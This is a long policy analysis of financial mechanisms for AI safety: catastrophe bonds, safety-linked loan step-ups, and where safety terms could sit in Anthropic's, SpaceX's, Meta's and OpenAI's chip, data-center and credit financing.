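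In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) doubt that a bond market alone could reveal the risk, because AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do, and somebody has to measure the risk before anyone can sell it. They conclude that catastrophe bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. The bonds are also expensive, because investors must set aside the full amount of the cover, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Trout has a commercial interest in underwriting because he works for an AI insurance company. But Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers proposal, is also listed as a contributor to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, though this does not imply that he agrees with every claim in it.

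*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes producing some of the missing data by adapting a US Treasury exercise to AI. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The same exercise for AI would help investors judge how large a loss could be, but not how likely it is, and they need both estimates to price a bond.

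According to the AI Frontiers proposal, even a failed sale would be informative because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors also turn bonds down for other reasons, such as an unclear trigger, and sponsors may not offer bonds at all. Nobody sold a cyber catastrophe bond to institutional investors under the usual US rules between January and early September 2026. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributes this to broader conditions in insurance and reinsurance, not to a change in cyber risk.

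Prices for new risks settle as investors gain experience. The rating agency AM Best found that the extra return investors demand because cyber catastrophe bonds are unfamiliar has shrunk but not disappeared, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

### Harm beyond the principal, and falling AI shares

Investors in a catastrophe bond cannot lose more than they put in. If they put in $100 million, any disaster large enough to take all of it costs them the same amount, whether it costs society $1 billion or $1 trillion. A developer would therefore save no more on its premium by making the larger disaster less likely than by making the smaller one less likely by the same amount.

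Liability law has a similar gap. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company has no further financial reason to reduce potential harm beyond what it could ever pay. The article recommends punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A bond could likewise raise its surcharge after a near miss, even without a claim.

The AI Frontiers proposal argues that better safety standards would also make worst-case disasters, including human extinction, less likely. That would be true of precautions that prevent both lesser and worst-case disasters, such as reliable containment. But a developer that improved only what its index or trigger covered would not necessarily reduce the worst-case risk.

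Catastrophe bonds usually appeal to investors because the disasters they cover, such as hurricanes, have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a payout would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time. This problem extends well beyond technology funds, because AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT, according to an estimate cited by Trout and colleagues.

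Under the proposal, investors could hedge the bond by betting against technology shares, which would pay off if a disaster made the shares fall. However, the bet loses money for as long as AI shares keep rising. A hedge fund might accept this for a coupon of 14%, but a cautious pension fund probably would not. The correlation between losses on the bond and falls in technology shares makes the cover more expensive but no less reliable for victims, since the collateral is in safe assets.

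A fully funded bond doesn't spread one developer's risk across many. Papyshev and colleagues argue that pooling works poorly for rare, severe events, and that the bond guarantees compensation when an insurer might be insolvent. But a developer could give victims the same guarantee by locking $100 million of its own money in escrow. Unlike escrow, the bond makes investors bear the loss and exposes the developer to a market price. For a company with billions in cash, that may not be worth $10 million a year.

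### Terms a safety-linked loan could borrow

The floating surcharge would be easy to adapt to a loan. Most performance-linked loans have a single target, so a trivial change in a score can decide the whole payment. A lender could instead add 2 basis points for each point a developer fell below an agreed index score. On a $1 billion loan, one point of random variation would then cost the developer $200,000 a year, and a real drop of 30 points would cost $6 million.

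Escrow would help with disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. With an escrow term, OpenAI would have started paying the higher rate into a separate account as soon as someone raised a credible objection, and an expert panel would later have given the money to the lenders or returned it to OpenAI.

In an ordinary loan, the lenders keep the step-up, so they earn more when the borrower is less safe. Under both catastrophe bond proposals, the payout helps compensate people who were harmed. A loan's step-up could also go to a compensation fund, but lenders would then want something else in return for monitoring safety.

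Lenders should also write, or at least approve, the definition of a failure, for the same reason that a bond issuer should not choose its own trigger. The rules for rotating and rechecking auditors could go into a loan almost unchanged.

Finally, a lender could include a covenant requiring the developer to hold a minimum amount of catastrophe cover, much as banks require insurance on an aircraft or a building. This would work only while someone was willing to sell the cover. After 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and companies could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans. According to Trout and colleagues, this grounded commercial aircraft and halted major construction projects. An AI disaster could likewise put every developer in breach of its covenant at once, including those that had nothing to do with the disaster. The covenant should therefore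 let a developer that cannot buy cover put its own money in escrow instead.

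## Anthropic's chip and data-center debt as a possible place for a safety term

It is hard to make an AI developer pay for missing a safety target, because other companies owe most of the debt that finances its chips and buildings. Lenders and suppliers have committed, or are considering, roughly $196 billion of financing for Anthropic and its computing capacity, of which Anthropic would owe about $57 billion.

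Anthropic is the best-documented borrower among the frontier developers because it published its main financing contracts in October 2026, before listing its shares. The share offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total.

### The $34.5 billion chip financing

In 2026, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group that committed $34.5 billion to provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Blackstone, another investment firm, and several global banks joined them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains the arrangement, which works like this:

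1. The investors lend to AI XPV Platform, an SPV. They release the money in about 16 stages as racks of chips arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
2. The SPV buys the racks and owns them.
3. Anthropic leases the racks from the SPV for five years.
4. The SPV uses Anthropic's lease payments to pay interest and repay the lenders.
5. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, it covers what the SPV still owes to the lenders with a backstop, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

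The debt has three classes. The SPV must repay A1 and A2 before B.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom backstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding, and the racks sold for $12 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would take all of it, Broadcom would pay them the $18 billion they were still owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. In practice the sums would be smaller, because the lenders release the money in stages and Anthropic's payments gradually reduce the debt.

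The B lenders and Broadcom therefore carry most of the risk that Anthropic fails. For this risk, the B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit on the backstop's value, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

A safety step-up in the SPV's debt would charge the SPV when Anthropic missed a safety target. The SPV only owns racks and collects rent, so it has no safety practices to improve. If the interest rate on the full $34.5 billion rose by 10 basis points, the SPV would owe another $34.5 million a year. Unless the lease allowed the SPV to raise Anthropic's rent, the extra interest would come out of the cash that protects the lenders, and Broadcom might eventually have to cover part of it.

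The lease is the better place for the term. Anthropic would pay more rent if it missed a target, and the lenders' interest rate could stay the same. The extra rent could go to a compensation fund.

Broadcom would want to approve the wording of any safety term in the lease. Its backstop starts when Anthropic defaults, so if the lease treated a safety failure as a default, Broadcom could owe billions because Anthropic published a safety report late. Raising Anthropic's rent after a safety failure, instead of declaring a default, would avoid this.

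Lenders could also ask for a safety certificate before each staged release of money, for example a reviewer's confirmation that Anthropic had run the evaluations it promised. With 16 releases in a little over a year, they would check every three or four weeks instead of once a year. However, withholding the money would also stop the delivery of chips that Broadcom and Google want to sell, so lenders would be under pressure to waive the condition, especially if Anthropic had already promised the capacity to customers.

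### A second chip deal, and what lenders get to see

Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a second chip financing, almost twice as large, on 26 October. A new SPV will raise $63 billion for Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The first-lien lenders have first claim on the equipment, ahead of the second-lien lenders. Broadcom provides "residual value support" for an amount equal to the first-lien debt. Such support usually means making up the difference if the equipment sells for less than an agreed value.

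An earlier version of the plan had $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). Anthropic offered Blackstone, the only provider of the committed part of the second-lien debt, a yield of more than 10%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026). That is at least 1.5 percentage points above the rate on the first deal's B class. The two deals differ in other ways, but the increase suggests that lenders have become more cautious about debt that depends on Anthropic alone.

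Lenders without a backstop would probably ask the most questions. Semafor reported in June that, in the first deal, Anthropic had resisted giving potential buyers of the B notes financial information that is normally disclosed, and that some of them declined to buy as a result. A company that won't show lenders its accounts is unlikely to send them safety evidence every year.

But Anthropic had just filed confidentially for its stock market listing, which may explain some of the reluctance. It has since published its accounts, and it has given METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It has also told investors that customers who violated its usage policy brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes. That share would be a poor safety KPI, because a usage policy covers much more than catastrophic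 misuse, but it shows that Anthropic can quantify at least one kind of misconduct.

### Data centers where Anthropic is a tenant's customer

Anthropic is even further removed from the debt that pays for its data centers. Epoch AI identified about $15.2 billion of debt at five sites, which will have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
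| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.200 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.300 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.250 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.700 billion |

At each site, a project company borrows money and owns the building. It rents the finished capacity to Fluidstack, a cloud-computing startup, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025) reports that at Abernathy, for example, the company selling the notes belonged indirectly to Fluidstack and TeraWulf, a cryptocurrency miner.

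Google backs the rent. If Fluidstack stopped paying at Lake Mariner, Google could either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that would go towards the debt. Investors liked this arrangement. Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion Lake Mariner bond, although Moody's and Fitch both rated it below investment grade. The bond pays 7.75%, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

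If a missed safety target raised that rate by 10 basis points, TeraWulf's project companies would owe an extra $3.2 million a year, even though TeraWulf cannot change how Anthropic tests Claude. To make Anthropic pay, TeraWulf would need a clause raising Fluidstack's rent, and Fluidstack would need a matching clause in its contract with Anthropic. Google would want to approve the rent clause because it might have to pay that rent. Covering all five sites could mean changing ten contracts for a fairly small incentive.

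Two other projects have similar layers:

- **Texas.** Nexus Data Centers is building a campus in Hubbard with a financing package of about $16 billion. Dina (2026), in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*, reports that Anthropic will be the main tenant and that Google has guaranteed the senior debt. A riskier loan of about $1.3 billion, in which Eagle Point Credit Management is the largest investor, ranks below the senior debt.
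- **Norway.** Volta Infra Holdings was seven months old when JPMorgan began approaching lenders about a $5 billion debt package for it, according to The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta’s AI data centre buildout* (2026). Volta will supply Anthropic from a campus that it leases from the bitcoin miner Bitdeer. The agreement with Anthropic is worth $10 billion, and a $1.3 billion letter of credit from JPMorgan supports it, according to Park, in *Anthropic Locks In $10B European Compute Bet With a Seven-Month-Old Startup*.

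The Norwegian project also has a timing problem, because Anthropic's contract lasts six years and Volta's site lease lasts sixteen. If Anthropic left after six years, a safety target in any debt still outstanding would be tied to a company that no longer used the building.

### The credit line

Anthropic owes some debt directly. In May 2025 it signed a $2.5 billion revolving credit facility with seven banks, including Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, SiliconANGLE reported. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao said at the time that the banks' support reflected the strength of the business and "the resonance of our mission", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Billions of Dollars in New Credit Amid IPO Preparations*. By September 2026 Anthropic was close to expanding the facility to $15 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*.

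Anthropic's credit line is the simplest contract to add a safety term to. Anthropic is the borrower and controls its own safety practices, and a few banks can agree to an amendment. Banks have already written performance terms into this kind of credit line for companies such as Philips and Teck Resources.

A safety term that changes the margin would have no effect if Anthropic never borrowed, and it may not need to. Mowshowitz reads its filing as showing about $131 billion on hand even before the listing. But the safety term could instead change the commitment fee that banks usually charge on the undrawn part of a credit line. One basis point on an undrawn $15 billion would be $1.5 million a year, more than the difference between meeting and missing the target on the $1 billion loan in the first section.

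Banks were in a poor position to demand a safety term in 2026. Outlook Business reported that the expansion attracted several banks that hoped for roles in Anthropic's stock market listing. A bank competing for that work had little reason to complicate the loan with a safety target. Anthropic could have offered a target itself, and it could still ask to amend the loan to include one.

Anthropic's stock market filing has 33 exhibits, including a credit agreement. A search in early December 2026 found no report of a safety-related covenant in the agreement, but reporters could easily have missed one among so many documents. Confirming whether there is one requires reading the agreement.

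Even without a specific safety covenant, the banks might have some rights after a serious safety failure. Corporate credit agreements usually require the borrower to obey the law, and SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its own safety framework. If Anthropic's agreement has the usual clause, violating the framework could also breach the agreement. But these clauses normally apply only when the violation would seriously harm the borrower's business or its ability to repay, and SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to do that.

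### The Broadcom notes

Anthropic's other direct debt is larger. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. An Anthropic subsidiary owes the rent every quarter under a separate equipment lease. Anthropic never receives cash for the notes, and Rijo explains that it adds the interest to the principal each quarter instead of paying it in cash.

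The interest therefore compounds. If Anthropic left $1 billion of notes unpaid for three years, they would grow to about $1.31 billion at the normal 9% rate and $1.47 billion at the 13% rate for notes issued in a Breach Period. The $160 million difference is far larger than the penalty on a typical sustainability-linked loan of the same size.

The note agreement defines what counts as a breach. The breaches are probably commercial, like the other known conditions in Anthropic's financing contracts, but one would have to read the definition to be sure that it excludes safety failures. Broadcom and Anthropic could add a safety failure by agreeing that a Breach Period also begins when an independent reviewer finds, for example, that Anthropic released a model without a required safeguard. They would not need anyone else's approval unless another contract required it.

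The higher rate applies only to new notes, and earlier ones apparently keep their 9%. A company with plenty of cash could therefore avoid the higher rate by paying its rent in cash until the period ended. A safety term would be harder to avoid if it changed the rate on all outstanding notes.

Broadcom would also be an odd choice to enforce a safety term. It has no particular expertise in AI safety, and because it earns more when Anthropic leases more chips, it might hesitate to declare a breach that would slow Anthropic's growth. It does have a great deal to lose if Anthropic fails, since it supports most of the debt in both chip deals.

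### Terms that already change with events

Several of Anthropic's contracts already have terms that change when a stated event happens, and lenders have accepted outside judgements of the company in at least one deal. These events are financial or commercial, but lawyers could reuse the wording for safety events.

| Contract | Event | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom notes | Anthropic issues notes in a Breach Period | They carry 13% instead of 9% |
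| Google's funding | Anthropic reaches revenue targets | Up to $30 billion can depend on this |
| Amazon's funding | Computing capacity reaches stated milestones | Amazon releases money |
| Kentucky data-center lease | Anthropic holds a strong investment-grade rating for three months | Google's rent guarantee ends |
| Some computing contracts | A supplier fails to secure financing, facilities or approvals | The supplier may not deliver the capacity |

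In early November, Anthropic had about $895.4 billion of commitments in total, of which $213.8 billion were subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Cape Fear Advisors. By the final prospectus, the total had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that some of its computing suppliers rely on outside financing, and that if this became scarce or expensive, it might get its capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

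A supplier's lenders therefore have some indirect power over Anthropic. They could refuse to finance a data center for a developer that had no outside safety audit. Refusal would be cruder than changing the interest rate by a few basis points because it would deny funding for the whole data center, and another lender could step in. But it would take effect before construction, when Anthropic still needed the money.

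Google's revenue targets may encourage Anthropic to release models too early. Anthropic redacted the figures, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the targets are. Suppose a new model needs two more months of work on its safeguards, and the delay would make Anthropic miss a target it must meet to receive several billion dollars. A safety-linked loan that charges $1 million or even $40 million a year for releasing the model too early could not offset that incentive. One remedy would be to extend the revenue deadline by the length of any pause that an independent reviewer confirms was for safety.

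The debt that Volta's bankers were marketing in October has another kind of outside trigger, a credit-rating provision. In *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) see this provision and the debt's high interest rates as signs that lenders are nervous.

### The first large debt deal after the listing

The Kentucky project is a more detailed example of a rating term. TeraWulf is preparing to sell about $5 billion of bonds to build a 401-megawatt campus for Anthropic on the site of an old aluminium smelter. Faisal (2026), relaying a Financial Times report in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, calls the sale the first big debt deal tied to Anthropic since the listing. On 4 December the sale was still days away and the bonds had no price or rating.

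Anthropic is more closely tied to this debt than to the Lake Mariner debt because it signed the Kentucky leases itself. The leases last 20 years and are worth about $19 billion. Google will guarantee the rent from the time the last data hall is running until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months.

TeraWulf expects that to happen in 2028. It plans to finish the buildings early that year, so if it is right about the rating, the guarantee may last only a few months. The forecast looks optimistic, and the guarantee could last for years. In June the rating agency KBRA gave Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, and EconoTimes noted that KBRA had relied on selected company data. Fund managers quoted after the listing expected BB, one step lower.

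Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay Google for the guarantee, so Anthropic already bears part of the cost of being a risky tenant. A safety term could be added to the guarantee fee more easily than to the bond. The parties could agree to raise Anthropic's part of the fee if it missed a safety target and lower it again when it met one. The bond's interest rate would stay fixed, and TeraWulf would not pay more because of Anthropic's conduct.

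Google trains competing models, so it would have a commercial interest in seeing the evidence behind the result. It would also collect more money if Anthropic missed the target. An independent reviewer should therefore decide whether Anthropic met the target and tell Google only the outcome. Any extra fee could go to someone other than Google.

A safety term could also adjust the rent. The Kentucky leases average about $950 million a year, so a 1% increase after a missed target would cost Anthropic $9.5 million a year. A 10-basis-point step-up on the bonds would cost TeraWulf $5 million. The parties would need to regularly review a target in a 20-year lease, since few of today's tests are likely to be useful in 2046.

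A credit rating might already reflect safety to a small extent. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster that led to huge lawsuits, its rating would probably fall, and the company would pay Google for longer. But a rating measures the risk to lenders, so it wouldn't change after a failure that badly harmed the public but hardly affected Anthropic's ability to pay.

### Who would have to sign

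Adding a safety term to the credit line or the Broadcom notes would require the fewest signatures. The chip leases cover much more money, but more parties would have to agree.

| Layer | Amount | Who would have to agree | Who would pay for a miss | Does the payer control AI safety? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit line | $15 billion | Anthropic and its banks | Anthropic | Yes |
| Supplier notes | Up to $42 billion | Anthropic and Broadcom | Anthropic | Yes |
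| Chip leases | $97.5 billion of debt in two deals | Anthropic, the SPV, its lenders and Broadcom | Anthropic if its rent rises, otherwise the SPV | Yes if Anthropic pays, no if the SPV does |
| Data-center debt | About $41 billion, including planned deals | The project company, its lenders, usually Google, and any company between the landlord and Anthropic | The project company, unless every contract passes on the cost | No, unless the cost reaches Anthropic |

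A contract would also have to specify which Anthropic entities the KPI covers. The subsidiary that owes rent to Broadcom may have few employees and no models, and would pass almost any safety test. The KPI should therefore cover the parent company and everything it controls.

An interest-rate step-up may not affect the people with the most power over the parent company's board. According to Anthropic's amended filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the outcome, and the trust's shares carry no economic rights. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A higher rate would mostly affect the managers who plan Anthropic's spending,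 who are probably the right people to reach if the target concerns something like audit access or the speed of shutdowns.

Anthropic may find a safety term easier to accept because it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh responsible AI development against shareholders' financial interests. They could therefore defend a loan that might cost shareholders more if Anthropic became less careful. Directors of an ordinary company could usually defend such a loan too, but they would have to argue that it was good for business.

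Most of the contracts described here already exist and would be slow to reopen, so a safety term has a better chance in new ones. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion deal as the start of a platform that could finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, for OpenAI and other frontier developers as well as Anthropic. The lenders and lawyers will probably reuse much of the first lease. If they added a safety clause to the next one, later leases could repeat it, and it could cover many times more chips than the first lease does.

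## Other developers' borrowing and what lenders would accept

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, borrows in its own name. OpenAI mostly leaves the borrowing to suppliers, such as the cloud company Oracle, that raise money to build computing capacity for it. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, and Meta do both. The table starts with the debt that binds the model developer most directly.

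| Developer | Deal | Who owes the debt | Amount | Interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Bonds, February 2026 | Alphabet | About $32 billion | 6.125% on the 100-year part |
| SpaceX | Bonds, June 2026 | SpaceX | Up to $25 billion | Up to 6.65% |
| SpaceX | Chip lease, November 2026 | Saturn Funding Trust, an SPV | About $44 billion | 8.259% on the largest part |
| Meta | Hyperion data center, October 2025 | Beignet Investor, an SPV | About $27 billion | 6.58% |
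| OpenAI | Oracle's fundraising, November 2026 | Oracle | About $10 billion of debt | – |

### Who owes the money

In February, Alphabet sold bonds in three currencies, including £1 billion of 100-year bonds. A step-up in one of these bonds would raise the interest paid by the company that trains Gemini. But most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so its lenders have little reason to study how DeepMind tests a model. Alphabet could also easily find other lenders if these asked for unusual terms.

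SpaceX needs lenders more, with $29.1 billion of long-term debt at the end of March (Treasury & Risk, 2026). Most of that was a $20 billion bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing that a company plans to replace. In June it sold its first investment-grade bonds to refinance the loan. The highest rate on those bonds was 6.65% (Hoffman, 2026, *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt*).

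In November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to buy Nvidia chips for SpaceX. They called it the largest chip financing to date, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026). The structure resembles Anthropic's chip leases. Saturn Funding Trust, an SPV that an Apollo company manages, will own the chips and lease them to SpaceX for a little over five years. The Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press) reports in *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资* (2026) that a "hell-or-high-water" clause in the lease obliges SpaceX to pay the rent unconditionally. The clause binds SpaceX almost as tightly as its own bond would, although a safety term would again belong in the lease.

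Meta has more freedom to leave its Hyperion data center in Louisiana. It moved the data center into a joint venture owned mostly by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl manages, and Beignet Investor sold the bonds that pay for it. Meta rents the buildings on four-year leases with options to extend. It has also promised to cover part of the investors' loss if it leaves and the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount. A safety term could change either the rent or how much of that loss Meta would cover.

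OpenAI has had a bank credit line, originally $4 billion, since October 2024, and it keeps raising money from investors. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a recent round. But OpenAI's contract with Oracle is far larger, at $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal* (Scott, 2026). That averages $60 billion a year.

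Oracle has to pay for much of the equipment before OpenAI pays Oracle. It raised $20 billion in November, about half in stock and half in debt (Faisal, 2026, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*). A safety step-up of 10 basis points on the roughly $10 billion of debt would cost Oracle about $10 million a year, while a 0.1% increase in the price of the computing contract would cost OpenAI about $60 million in an average year.

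It may also be too late to add a term to the financing for this contract. Oracle now says the contract is fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), and EconoTimes reports that delivery does not depend on further talks with vendors (*Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026).

Alphabet owes its debt directly but hardly needs any particular lender. OpenAI needs enormous sums, but other companies owe most of the debt. SpaceX is in between, and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, likewise places its finances between those of mature companies like Google and Meta and those of startups like OpenAI and Anthropic. The rating agency S&P expects SpaceX to spend more cash than it earns until 2030 and its borrowings to reach $132 billion in 2028, according to Advisor Perspectives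 (2026).

SpaceX will therefore have to borrow again several times. xAI scored only 0.65 out of 4.0 in the latest AI Safety Index. A lender trying out a safety term would have more influence over SpaceX than over Alphabet, and would probably find more to improve there than at Anthropic.

### What rating agencies look at

Rating agencies tell lenders how likely they are to be repaid with interest. The key considerations that the rating agency KBRA (2026) lists for debt secured on AI computing equipment include how durable the cash flow is, what power costs, whether the hardware stays competitive, how much depends on one customer and whether another operator could take over. AI safety is not on the list, but a serious accident could affect several of these items, for example by driving away the main customer.

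KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* (2026) identifies the central credit question in leasing chips to a second customer as whether customers would keep using them at an attractive price. A chip that still works can be nearly worthless as collateral if nobody wants to rent it.

Moody's reasons for its SpaceX rating are also financial. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that Moody's rated the company as a telecommunications business because Starlink, its satellite internet service, brings in most of the revenue. The AI expansion limits the rating because it costs a lot, keeps cash flow negative and has unpredictable returns. Since the rating is based on the satellite business, bad behavior by an xAI model would affect it only if it caused considerable financial damage.

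Lease terms show that lenders protect rental income most carefully. KBRA gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a data-center project in Michigan, partly because tenants have limited rights to end their leases and few opportunities to reduce the rent. In KBRA's main forecast, the project has an average of $1.14 of cash for each dollar it owes its lenders, so it could lose about 12% of its cash before falling short. Since the tenants pay the operating costs, a seven-week rent holiday in one year would use up that margin.

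### Safety failures that would hurt repayment

An unsafe developer could become a worse borrower, but a lender's loss would depend on what secures the debt. An unsecured lender relies on the developer's cash, while a lender to a special-purpose vehicle that owns the chips can also take them and rent them to someone else.

| Event | Unsecured lender | Lender secured on chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large lawsuit or fine | Less cash to repay the debt | Little effect if the rent continues |
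| Thieves copy the model | Revenue falls as cheaper copies appear | Chips keep most of their value |
| Customers move to a safer rival | Revenue falls | The rival may want the chips |
| Regulators restrict the whole industry | Revenue falls | Rent and resale value may fall together |

The last row should worry chip lenders most. If one developer's model caused a disaster and governments responded by limiting how all developers train or deploy advanced models, the developer might default just as demand for chips collapsed. Its lenders would then have to sell the racks when there were few buyers. A careful lender would want every developer to be safe, including those it has not lent to, but a loan gives it influence only over the borrower.

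A self-interested lender can offer an interest rate discount for better safety practices roughly equal to the fall in the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of its money it would lose in a default. If better practices cut the yearly chance of a default caused by an accident from 0.5% to 0.3%, and the lender would lose half its money in such a default, its expected loss falls by 0.2 percentage points × 50%, or 10 basis points a year. These probabilities are invented, and a lender that dislikes risk might offer a somewhat larger discount. But to justify a difference of 400 basis points at the same loss rate, the yearly chance of default would have to fall by 8 percentage points.

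That 10 basis points is about the size of ordinary adjustments in sustainability-linked loans, but it leaves out nearly all the harm to other people. If an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public but the developer kept paying its debts, the lenders would lose nothing. Commercial lenders therefore have a financial reason to accept a small safety term, but only someone who also cares about the public's losses has a reason to pay for a large one.

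### Safety measures that would hurt repayment

Safety precautions can also reduce the money available for repayment. A developer loses revenue when it delays a release, and still has to pay for its chips when it stops training.

If SpaceX repaid the whole $44 billion under its chip lease in 20 equal quarterly payments at 8% interest, it would owe about $2.7 billion a quarter, or $29.5 million a day. If it then paused for eleven days, as OpenAI did in September, and all the leased chips stood idle, it would owe about $325 million in rent for those days. Using the chips for other work would lower the cost of the pause, but SpaceX would still owe the same rent.

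The hell-or-high-water clause protects the lenders from a short pause because SpaceX has to pay the rent anyway. It puts the whole cost on the developer, which makes pausing less attractive to the people who decide on it. A term that suspended the rent would remove that disincentive, but it would also remove one of the protections that KBRA praised in the Michigan leases.

A reserve would be easier for lenders to accept because they would still receive every payment on time. The developer could set aside two weeks' rent, about $410 million in this example, and use it only when an independent reviewer confirmed that a pause was for safety. SpaceX would still bear the cost, but managers would not have to find the money during an emergency. The reserve would do little for a pause lasting six months, and lenders would probably oppose any term that encouraged one.

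Lenders would also probably accept terms that give them information, such as copies of outside audits and prompt notice of incidents. They are less likely to accept a right to block a model's release. American courts can hold a lender liable if it takes too much control of a borrower's business, so a bank's lawyers would advise against such a right even if the developer agreed to it.

### How much money a safety term would move

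If Anthropic drew its whole $15 billion credit line, a difference of 5 basis points would be worth $7.5 million a year, and 25 basis points $37.5 million. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 was $47 billion, or $37.5 million about every seven hours.

| Debt | 5 basis points | 25 basis points | 400 basis points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's credit line, $15 billion | $7.5 million | $37.5 million | $600 million |
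| Anthropic's Broadcom notes, $42 billion | $21 million | $105 million | $1.68 billion |
| SpaceX's chip notes, $44 billion | $22 million | $110 million | $1.76 billion |
| S&P's forecast for SpaceX in 2028, $132 billion | $66 million | $330 million | $5.28 billion |

The figures are for a full year with all the debt outstanding. Only the Broadcom notes have a known difference of 400 basis points, and the $1.68 billion is a maximum that assumes Anthropic issues all $42 billion at the higher rate. That maximum would be about 13 days of revenue at the May pace, enough for any company's managers to notice.

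Whether a lower interest rate changes a developer's behaviour depends on how the saving compares with the cost of being careful. Suppose a new model would bring in a tenth of Anthropic's May revenue, or about $12.9 million a day. Delaying it for three days would cost more than the company could save in a year from a 25-basis-point difference on its credit line. Some of the delayed revenue would arrive later, so the true cost is lower. Even so, the saving might pay for an audit or better records, but it could hardly pay for two months of extra work on safeguards.

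Ordinary market movements are also much larger than these adjustments. SpaceX paid at most 6.65% on its June bonds, and by late October Hoffman expected the most expensive part of the chip financing to cost as much as 8.75%, or 210 basis points more. The two kinds of debt have different structures, so not all of that difference comes from a change in investors' mood. But a finance director who has just seen borrowing costs rise that much is unlikely to worry about another 5 basis points.

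### Why lenders might not ask

When many lenders compete for a deal, the borrower can ignore one that makes extra demands. SpaceX received $89 billion of orders for its June sale of up to $25 billion of bonds (Stanciuc, 2026, *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*). An investor who insisted on a safety target would have had to compete with at least $64 billion of orders that SpaceX turned away. The arrangers of the chip financing also increased it from a proposed $40.2 billion after it attracted more money than planned.

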